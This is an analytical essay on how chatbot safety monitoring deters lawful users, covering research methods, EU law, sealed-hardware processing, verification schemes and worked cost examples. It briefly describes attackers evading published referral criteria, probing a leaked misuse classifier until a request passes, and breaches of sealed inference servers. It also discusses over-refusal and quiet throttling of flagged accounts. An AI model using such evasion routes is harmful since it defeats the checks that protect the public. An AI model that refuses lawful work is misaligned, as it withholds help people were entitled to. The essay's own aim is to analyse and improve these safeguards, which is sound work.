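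One great advantage of old logs is that the study cannot influence what participants type. Karnam and colleagues' participants wrote their messages before they knew researchers would read them. Their chat histories run from December 2022 to January 2026, a period that includes OpenAI's disclosure in August 2025 that it might call the police. Researchers could look for a change that month, though 300 people are far too few to detect a loss of one question in twenty. The study also required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes anyone who was put off early.

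WildChat, a widely used public collection, has the opposite problem, because its users knew in advance that their conversations would be shared. In an experiment on such people, a monitoring notice would probably have less effect than on people who felt unobserved, because they had already accepted one observer. Conversations that users publish themselves, as in *ShareChat* (2025), avoid that problem, but users are unlikely to publish the embarrassing ones.

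None of these data include people who never opened an account because they distrust the companies, and online survey panels barely reach them. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) found that under 5% of the 500 Americans recruited in September 2025 through Prolific, a website for paid research, had never used a chat model, compared with 66% of the US public.

### What the companies could count

A company doesn't need volunteers, and it can now count topics without having staff read conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants. Software groups similar answers, Claude writes a description of each group, and analysts see only the groups with enough different users. The tool assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right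 category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about \$49.

Claude could record each conversation's topic, whether the user gave personal details, whether the user wanted evidence for or against a view, and whether Claude refused. Researchers could then compare the totals by week or by which notice people saw. The refusal records would help them distinguish the effects of over-refusal from those of users' fear. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement accompanying the paper, reports that the company has also used the tool to find harmless subjects that its classifiers wrongly flagged, including job seekers' résumés and programming questions about security. Those subjects would be good places to look for deterred users.

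Researchers should not ask Claude whether a user seems to be holding back. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that when a question demands a judgement about every conversation, Claude makes one even with little evidence. If frightened users also replace "overdose" with something vaguer, Claude may classify the conversation under another topic, which would make it look as if fewer people were asking about overdoses.

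In a 2026 pilot, teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies for the tool. Each got results from about 250,000 conversations. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release, and the same approach would work for a publicised ban. An even split would give 125,000 conversations before the ban and 125,000 after. That is just above the 116,000 needed in each period to detect a fall in a topic's share from 5% to 4.75%, if nearly every conversation comes from a different user. Detecting the same proportional fall for a topic with a 0.5% share would take a sample about ten times as large.

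The tool also drops any group with too few users, so a rare topic could disappear from the results when people start avoiding it. Each study draws a fresh sample, so researchers can't follow the same person over time. The pilot left out business accounts, so it missed any nurse who uses Claude through a hospital's subscription.

Google has a comparable tool. *Urania* (2025) describes a version with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published totals reveal almost nothing about any single conversation. Google used it in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) to ask multiple-choice questions about conversations involving images. The guarantee depends on adding random noise, which barely affects the totals for common topics but could hide a small change in a rare one.

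Outside researchers depend on the companies for all of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs". In the pilot, Anthropic could review the results for privacy, dangerous information, confidential business information and accuracy, but could not block findings for being inconvenient. It removed or redacted between 2% and 3% of the groups of conversations, some because they described ways around its safeguards, and a study of sensitive topics might lose more.

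European law may soon give researchers access to data without relying on a company's goodwill. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, with extra duties that apply from January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It is unclear whether this covers ordinary chats as well as web searches. Even if it does, researchers could analyse records but could not decide who sees a notice.

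### People in distress

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning. At that rate, a trial with 116,000 people per group would show a notice about police reports to about 175 such people in a typical week. Some might stop talking to the chatbot even though they have no one else to talk to. The company would see only a drop in conversations about suicide, which it could easily mistake for an improvement.

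The trial may still be justified, because the notice is true and users arguably have a right to know what it says. The control group, who don't see the notice, may have more reason to complain than the people who do. But this argument only covers accurate notices. Exaggerating the chance of a police visit to get a clearer result would frighten people about something that isn't happening, and the trial would measure the effect of a false notice instead of a true one.

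Asking for consent reduces the risk of harm but tells participants that someone is studying them. As a compromise, the company could invite users to join unspecified research months before the experiment and explain it afterwards. It should also keep the notice out of any conversation that already shows signs of crisis, and let an independent board stop the trial. Besides the number of crisis conversations, the board would need to look at other measures, such as whether people still open the helpline links that ChatGPT offers.

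For this group, researchers could reverse the experiment, reassuring users instead of frightening them. If OpenAI still doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, it could tell a random half of users so and tell the rest nothing. If the reassured users then talk about suicide more often than the rest, fear had probably been keeping some of them quiet.

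## Designs that keep safety monitoring and deter fewer lawful users

Telling users that OpenAI doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police would make its monitoring less frightening without making it weaker. Supporters of a third position in the dispute build on cases like this, arguing that deterrence depends mostly on how a company monitors. If they are right, a company could keep looking for would-be attackers while discouraging far fewer questions from nurses, novelists and security researchers.

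### Why the method could matter more than the scanning

A company can sometimes avoid deterring lawful users without weakening its safety monitoring. The nurse who wanted to know a lethal dose of morphine, for example, would have asked if she had been sure of the rules, even with a classifier just as good at catching poisoners.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already found and reviewed the attacker's account, so reading more harmless conversations would not have helped. People seem to react to particular features of monitoring. Stoycheff's participants held back political views after reading about cookies, but not after reading about content moderation.

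Users may fear being read, being punished, or both. Let $r$ be the chance, in the user's eyes, that a person reads her question, and $R$ how much she would mind. Let $b$ be the chance of a penalty and $B$ its cost. Her expected cost is

$$rR + bB.$$

A woman asking about an abortion may have a very large $R$, and a recruiter pasting résumés may have a large $B$. Hardware that prevents staff from reading conversations lowers $r$, which helps the woman but does little for the recruiter. He would benefit more from a fast appeal, since that lowers $B$, though it does nothing for her. A company that misjudges what its users fear could therefore spend a great deal on a new design without bringing back any of the questions they had stopped asking.

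Christakis has developed this position furthest, in ten recommendations for chatbot companies that are meant to preserve safety monitoring. He concedes that they still need testing. He contrasts "promise-based" privacy, which depends on a policy the company can rewrite, with "constraint-based" privacy, which depends on technical and organisational limits to what insiders can do. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that encryption and related tools can support strong safety checks without making routine human access the default.

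Each of these designs can reduce deterrence only by changing what users believe. If nobody notices a better system, it spares people some intrusion, but they still won't ask the questions that monitoring deterred. Users can't distinguish Christakis's promises from constraints if they have read about neither.

### Rules and error figures that users can look up

OpenAI published an unusually clear rule in October 2026. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, not reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons, and avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm attacks caused. Constantin quotes the company as saying the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs.

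A historian who reads this knows what will be refused and needn't wonder whether a reviewer would believe her. An attacker learns nothing useful from it, because no cover story gets around the limit. But the historian doesn't get her reconstruction either, so OpenAI's rule is clear but refuses some lawful requests. That may be acceptable for details that few people need. It would be a poor rule for morphine, because the nurse needs the same number as the poisoner, and she needs it to keep a patient alive.

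For subjects like hers, the rule has to depend on purpose, and the objection that publishing thresholds helps people evade them becomes serious. Companies can keep the technical cut-offs secret because lawful users don't need to know a classifier's passing score, but those users do need to know what could lead to a ban or a police visit. If OpenAI announced that it referred users to the police only when they named a target, a weapon and a date, an attacker would leave out the date. If it published examples of violent fiction that its reviewers had cleared, an attacker could imitate them.

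One reply is that many dangerous users aren't that careful. The woman in Florida and the Brazilian farmer both allegedly stated explicitly what they meant to do. People in that state of mind seem unlikely to study a policy page first, and those who do may already know how to disguise a request. Clearer criteria would probably make careful attackers somewhat harder to detect but have very little effect on detecting impulsive ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how many users belong to each group, so outsiders can only guess how much detection would be lost.

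Publishing error figures reveals much less. It doesn't change what the software catches, and it could correct the estimate of the recruiter who, after one forum post, puts her risk at 1 in 500. Suppose a company reported that users held 2 million conversations about drug doses in a month, and that it closed 40 accounts over them and later restored 10. A nurse could see that the risk of a ban was about 1 in 50,000 per conversation and at least a quarter of the bans were wrong. She would learn almost nothing from a total for all topics, because errors cluster in particular kinds of work.

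OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo reports that it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, give anonymised examples, and include "relevant data". OpenAI has not said which figures it will include. It has not committed to publishing bans, referrals by country, or the number of conversations that ChatGPT ends automatically. It has promised only to share "meaningful findings", which it will select itself.

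The report's anonymised examples could matter more to users than its totals. If every example describes someone planning a massacre, a novelist will learn that OpenAI catches such people, but not how it treats novelists. A few cases that reviewers dismissed, with the reasons, would help her more. There is no evidence yet that people change what they ask after reading such a report, and most users will never open it. Journalists will, though, and they could cite its figures when they next cover an arrest.

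### Notices and what EU law requires

Christakis recommends a standard notice in the interface stating that people may review some chats and how long the company keeps them. Where feasible, he also wants companies to tell users when they escalate one of their conversations to a human reviewer, or at least to give users a log they can check.

Under the second proposal, a company would tell users whenever a human reviewer read their conversations. At present, a user who hears nothing can't tell whether her conversation went unread or a reviewer read it and dismissed the flag. If the company reliably sent notices, users who received none could conclude that no reviewer had opened their chats. In the earlier invented example of 100 million conversations, human reviewers read 2,000 harmless ones and 941 dangerous ones. Notifying those users would reassure nearly everyone else, provided they knew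 the company had promised to send notices.

Those 2,000 people might react badly. Penney argues that a threat aimed at one person chills more than general awareness of surveillance, and "a member of staff read your conversation and found nothing wrong" is personal even though it's meant kindly, so a log that users can open when they choose seems better than an alert. Notifying the other 941 is harder, because a notice would alert a would-be attacker, who could then delete his messages or switch to another tool. A company could delay or withhold notice when it refers someone to the police. Not receiving a notice would then be slightly less reassuring, but not by much if such cases are as rare as OpenAI's 200 or so a quarter.

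The opposite worry about general notices is that they could create fear of monitoring. Many users know little about who can see their chats, and a truthful notice can only raise $r$ and $b$ for someone who thinks nobody is watching. But the wording may matter a good deal, since alarming articles about data collection had a small effect in the Swiss experiment, while calm lessons on the subject had no significant effect on Austrian students' behavior. A notice with reassuring facts, such as how rarely staff read a chat, would probably deter fewer people than one that mentions only the police.

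A company can't keep users unaware of monitoring indefinitely. They would eventually learn about it from a news story about an arrest or a contractor, and the story wouldn't include error rates. Still, a company that tells a largely unaware public about monitoring should expect people to stop asking some questions at first, and it has no evidence that better information will lead them to ask all of those questions again.

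In the European Union, Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell them, at that moment, what it will use the data for, who or what kinds of recipients will get it, and how long the company will keep it or how it will decide how long. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a closely related duty in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about an EU agency that had passed coded comments to a consultancy. The Court held that the duty applies before any transfer and depends on what the collector knows, not on whether the recipient can identify anyone.

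Constantin applies the ruling to the contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies. On this reading, OpenAI must tell users about the contractors even though they don't see usernames. When the news site 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the story came out. Whether or not a help page satisfies the law, it doesn't reach many people at the moment they type.

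Christakis praises the candour of Gemini's warning about human reviewers. But Christakis also cites the European data protection authorities' task force on ChatGPT, which concluded that a company can't shift its own legal responsibility onto users by telling them to be careful what they type.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services that suspend or close an account for breaking the rules to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including whether they used automated means. It is unclear whether an ordinary conversation with an assistant counts as hosting, which the law defines as storing information at a user's request. If it does, a letter rejecting an appeal without naming a message or rule would be hard to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic already hear appeals, but neither promises to identify the offending message. A recruiter who knew which résumé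 had caused the problem could keep using ChatGPT for the rest.

Neither law clearly requires a company to tell a user about a flag that a reviewer dismissed. She can ask under Article 15 of the GDPR for a copy of her personal data, which may well include safety scores, but she would first have to suspect that a flag existed.

### Keeping less, and using it for less

Short retention protects users from people who seek their conversations later, such as a litigant's lawyer, a hacker or a curious employee, but not from a reviewer who reads a flagged message the same afternoon. It would have helped the teenager whose ChatGPT history ended up in his lawsuit.

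Deleting all conversations immediately would let some misuse go undetected, because it is visible only across several exchanges. OpenAI's older checks for business customers with zero data retention judge each exchange on its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes queries that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. Anthropic responded to such risks by keeping more data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), business customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must accept 30 days of retention.

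A company could shorten retention where the record is least useful by returning a conversation to the ordinary deletion schedule once a reviewer has dismissed its flag. Anthropic instead keeps flagged text and safety scores for years. Christakis explains that the scores help the company see whether a classifier is flagging conversations more or less often over time. Anthropic could track that without linking the scores to users, but it would then be unable to notice when one user had accumulated many dismissed flags. Such a pattern could indicate a patient attacker or someone with a lawful reason for the conversations, such as a toxicologist.

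Some users care less about retention than about what the company does with the record. Christakis wants separate controls for training, product analytics and safety, so that people can accept scanning for threats without accepting the rest. He found that at least two of the five services let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a user's choice to keep a conversation out of training. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, with personalisation on by default. If users also have memory switched on, their past chats can influence which advertisements they see.

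Barring companies from using safety data for training or advertising would not reduce detection, so it has the smallest downside of these designs for the public, though not for the company. A Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites suggests people would welcome it. Of more than 2,000 US adults asked in 2024, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and only 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising. But the purpose of sharing a conversation made no detectable difference to the people Tran and colleagues surveyed. Users may dislike anyone having the conversation at all, and a bar on other uses would not change that.

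### Scoring inside sealed hardware

Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but an ordinary AI server must decrypt a prompt to answer it. The text is then readable in memory, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Confidential computing prevents this exposure with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot access.

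Before sending a user's request, the device gets a certificate from the sealed machine. The machine's chip signs the certificate, which identifies exactly which code is running, and the device compares this with published fingerprints of the approved code. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system in which a third party holds the ledger of fingerprints. If the code matches, the device encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta doesn't have, and only the approved code can read the request.

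A misuse classifier could run inside the same sealed machine. It would score each conversation and release the text to a reviewer only if the score passed a high threshold. In the invented example, reviewers read 2,000 harmless conversations out of 100 million, so a lawful user's $r$ would be about 1 in 50,000. A careful company without a sealed machine might read no more than that, but its staff would still be able to read the rest. With the sealed machine, staff could read the rest only if someone changed the code, and that change would show up in the certificate.

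Christakis proposes offering this kind of protection as a labelled "Sealed Mode", starting with health. The company would not train on these conversations or show advertisements beside them, and it would delete them quickly. Staff would read a conversation only in exceptional cases that met set criteria, and each access would leave an audit trail. Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could remember a user's medications and allergies, so patients could get answers that account for them without giving up privacy. These details would be kept in a separate profile that the user can view and delete.

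One objection is that abusers would use the mode for everything. Christakis answers that it could refuse questions outside health, and that automated checks could still release the most serious cases to staff. That deals with someone who wants help with malware, but a poisoner's question about morphine is a health question, just like a nurse's. On such topics, a low threshold for release means staff will read many nurses' questions, while a high one means some poisoners' questions will stay sealed.

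Users who see a sealed option may also infer that their other chats are not sealed, and some may worry that choosing it looks suspicious. A company could avoid that worry by making sealed chats the default for health questions, but it would then have to rely on software to recognise those questions.

Christakis cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's system for WhatsApp as proof that sealed processing works at consumer scale. The browser company Brave now also offers it for conversations with one open-weight model in its Leo assistant, according to *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*. These systems make the privacy half of his proposal credible, but they don't show that a classifier sealed inside one can find dangerous users as well as OpenAI's staff can by reading the surrounding conversation.

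Among designs for business customers, OpenAI's has come closest to combining safety monitoring with privacy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. The text stays on the customer's own systems. In another version, still in development at the time, OpenAI stores the text encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the content. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal. Images flagged as possible child abuse material are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them.

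OpenAI has since begun testing sealed processing of the prompts themselves with a small group of customers. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September. That scheme stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, and sends alerts straight to the customer without an Anthropic employee looking at the conversation.

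Both schemes protect the customer, which is usually an employer. If a nurse asks about lethal doses on a hospital account, OpenAI's staff can't read her question, but the alert may go to the hospital. That could be worse for her than the old arrangement if she dreads a conversation with her manager more than having a stranger read her question. Employers who want staff to ask freely would need their own rules on who sees alerts and when.

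A company also can't simply extend the business design to consumers, whom OpenAI's scheme doesn't cover. When the account holder is the person planning an attack, he holds the keys and won't share the evidence. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account had worked this way, OpenAI would have learned that it involved violence and how severe the risk seemed, but would have had nothing specific to tell the police. A consumer version needs a way to release the text. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI said it was working on one. It promised that conversations would be private even from employees, except that automated systems would look for serious misuse and might refer threats to life or plans to harm others for human review.

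The other difficulty is detecting an attack that someone spreads over ten accounts so that none looks dangerous. OpenAI lists coordination between accounts as a risk, and its software can compare exchanges without showing them to staff. But the announcement does not explain how it would connect accounts whose owners hold different keys. Investigators also cannot follow a hunch, since they can look only for patterns that someone has already programmed the system to find. Better software could help, but some loss of detection seems unavoidable. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems.

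Recent breaches give users another reason for caution. In November 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many AI providers, disconnected three of them after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only sealed processing. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, found that the breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker used a flaw in the approved code to run malicious code inside the sealed machine.

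These are small companies, and Apple or OpenAI may do better. Even so, a certificate guarantees only that particular code is running, and users must still trust that someone has checked that the code is safe. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) compares such systems with encrypted messengers like Signal, where only the participants can read a conversation. With a chatbot, a machine at the company's end always has to read the conversation.

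No study has tested whether people ask more freely when a chatbot is sealed. Removing personal details made little difference in Tran and colleagues' survey, but every scenario in it involved someone receiving the text. Most sealed conversations are never passed to anyone, which may matter much more to users than removing personal details.

### Counting topics instead of reading chats

A company can use a tool like Anthropic's Clio to learn that fraudsters have adopted a new trick, or that its classifier keeps flagging résumés, without anyone opening a chat. This protects users from staff reading their chats out of curiosity and from some of the routine reading that companies do to improve their products.

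Such a tool can't find one person planning an attack, because it hides any group with too few users. So it can replace people reading conversations for research and some quality checks, but not for the review of serious flags. Contractors who judge whether a particular reply was flattering also need to see that reply, although they could use conversations that users volunteered.

The underlying logs still exist, so a court could still demand them. Users are unlikely to feel much difference unless the company also stops reading conversations when the tool makes that unnecessary, and tells users it has stopped.

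### Verified professionals

An access programme checks who someone is or what they do, then relaxes the limits on their account. GPT-6 Astra completed most exploit-writing tests with the access OpenAI gives verified defenders, but hardly ever completed them under the ordinary safeguards. Most of that gain comes from fewer refusals, but verification should also reduce deterrence, because an approved penetration tester no longer has to worry that the company thinks she is a criminal.

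Verifying a lawful user's account protects her from the classifier's mistakes, but it doesn't stop her conversations from being read, and it ties her questions more closely to her name. A company may also want closer records of verified accounts, since criminals would pay well for one. If an attacker gets past the checks with a forged letter or stolen password, the company loses some ability to detect misuse, though it then has a name and records to investigate.

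Nurses and lawyers appear on professional registers, but many other people with good reasons to ask, such as novelists, self-taught programmers and patients, have no credential to show. Christakis suggests a mode with stricter, independently verifiable retention limits for academics, lawyers, doctors, journalists and whistleblowers, but whistleblowers would have to prove that they are whistleblowers, which is what they most need to keep secret. An outside body could confirm that an account belongs to a registered nurse without revealing her name. ChatGPT already uses an outside company, Persona, to confirm the age of adults it mistakes for teenagers. However, an email address, a payment card and a long chat history will identify most users anyway.

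Verifying some users could leave those who stay unverified worse off than before. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask how to break into a certain kind of system, and 100 of them are criminals. If 7,900 lawful users get verified, the remaining 2,100 still include the 100 criminals, so criminals' share of unverified users rises from 1% to almost 5%. The company then has a reason to flag that group more aggressively, and a student who can't get verified faces more suspicion than before the professionals were verified. The company can leave the threshold for unverified users where it was, but it would have to resist the pressure that made Anthropic widen Fable 5's safety margin.

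### One query under two designs

A security researcher has a client's written permission to test its payroll system. She wants ChatGPT to explain how attackers get past a certain kind of login check. The explanation would save her an hour of work, worth \$100. In this example, the model would answer.

She has read that the rules prohibit breaching "another's system" but isn't sure whether that includes a client's. Under silent flagging, she estimates a 10% chance that her question breaks the rules and, if it does, a 20% chance that the system catches her. If the question is allowed, she estimates a 1% chance of a mistaken penalty. Her total risk of losing the account is therefore 2.9%. Losing it would cost her \$5,000, so her expected cost is \$145, and she doesn't ask. If she did ask, the company might flag her and quietly make the model more cautious on her account. She would see only that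 ChatGPT had become less helpful, and might blame a new version.

In the second design, a published rule says that researchers may ask about attacks on systems they have permission to test. She has verified her employer, and her chance of breaking the rules falls to 1%, which remains because she might misread the client's permission. The classifier takes her verified status into account, so she puts the chance of a mistaken penalty at 0.2%. If the company penalises her, it must name the message and the rule, and she can send the client's letter. She expects an 80% chance of recovering a wrongly closed account within two days, losing \$300 of work. A mistaken ban then costs her \$1,240 on average instead of \$5,000.

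| Invented design | Chance she is breaking the rules | Chance of a penalty by mistake | Expected cost | Does she ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent flagging | 10% | 1% | \$145 | No |
| Silent flagging, plus the appeal | 10% | 1% | \$111 | No |
| Published rule only | 1% | 1% | \$60 | Yes |
| Published rule and verification | 1% | 0.2% | \$20 | Yes |
| Published rule, verification and appeal | 1% | 0.2% | \$12 | Yes |

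The published rule makes the decisive difference here, as it did for the nurse. The appeal alone would not persuade her, because she worries mostly that she has broken the rules, and an appeal would not help if she had. It would help much more if she mainly worried about being flagged by mistake.

Verification saves her about \$40 a question. If applying takes two hours, or \$200 of her time, it pays for itself after about five questions, so a full-time tester would apply and an occasional one might rely on the rule. Every row uses a 20% chance that the system catches a prohibited question. That figure is too high for the second design, because some criminals would read the rule and claim to have a client. Since anyone can type that claim, the rule works best when the company asks for proof before giving the most dangerous kinds of help and accepts the claim without proof for explanations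 people could find in a textbook.

### Who checks the company

A user can't see a release threshold or count dismissed flags, so almost all these designs depend on someone else to confirm that the company does what it says. Christakis describes a range of options. The company could declare that it complies, which is quick but hard to verify. It could follow a technical standard, which takes years to write. Or a regulator could certify the company, perhaps under the GDPR's existing certification rules. Certification would carry the most weight but might not keep up with changes to the product. Christakis doesn't choose among these options and insists only that someone independent can check.

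Publishing a sealed service's code helps because auditors can then confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to release all the software that runs its sealed service for this reason. But someone still has to audit the code. Miller knows of one professional audit, from 2025, of the software beneath several sealed providers, and the other reviewers Miller found were volunteers. One volunteer group noted in August that a control route in NEAR AI's system required no password, but missed two other flaws that let an attacker exploit the route in November. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness in another service's encryption that would have let an insider read the answers.

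Anyone with a copy of the misuse classifier can test dangerous requests against it until one gets through. The company could therefore publish the code that decides when text leaves the sealed machine, but show the classifier only to auditors bound to secrecy. Users would then have to trust the auditors, which is still better than trusting the company alone.

Auditors checking how often reviewers make mistakes would ordinarily have to read flagged conversations, so one more stranger would see them. To check for wrongful flags, they can instead write their own test questions, as SecureBio did for GPT-6 Astra, and phrase them as nurses, novelists and penetration testers would. If they sent 3,000 harmless questions of one kind and the system flagged none, they could be about 95% confident that it flags fewer than 0.1% of such questions. The company would have to tell them which questions it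 flagged silently, because outsiders can see only refusals, warnings and bans.
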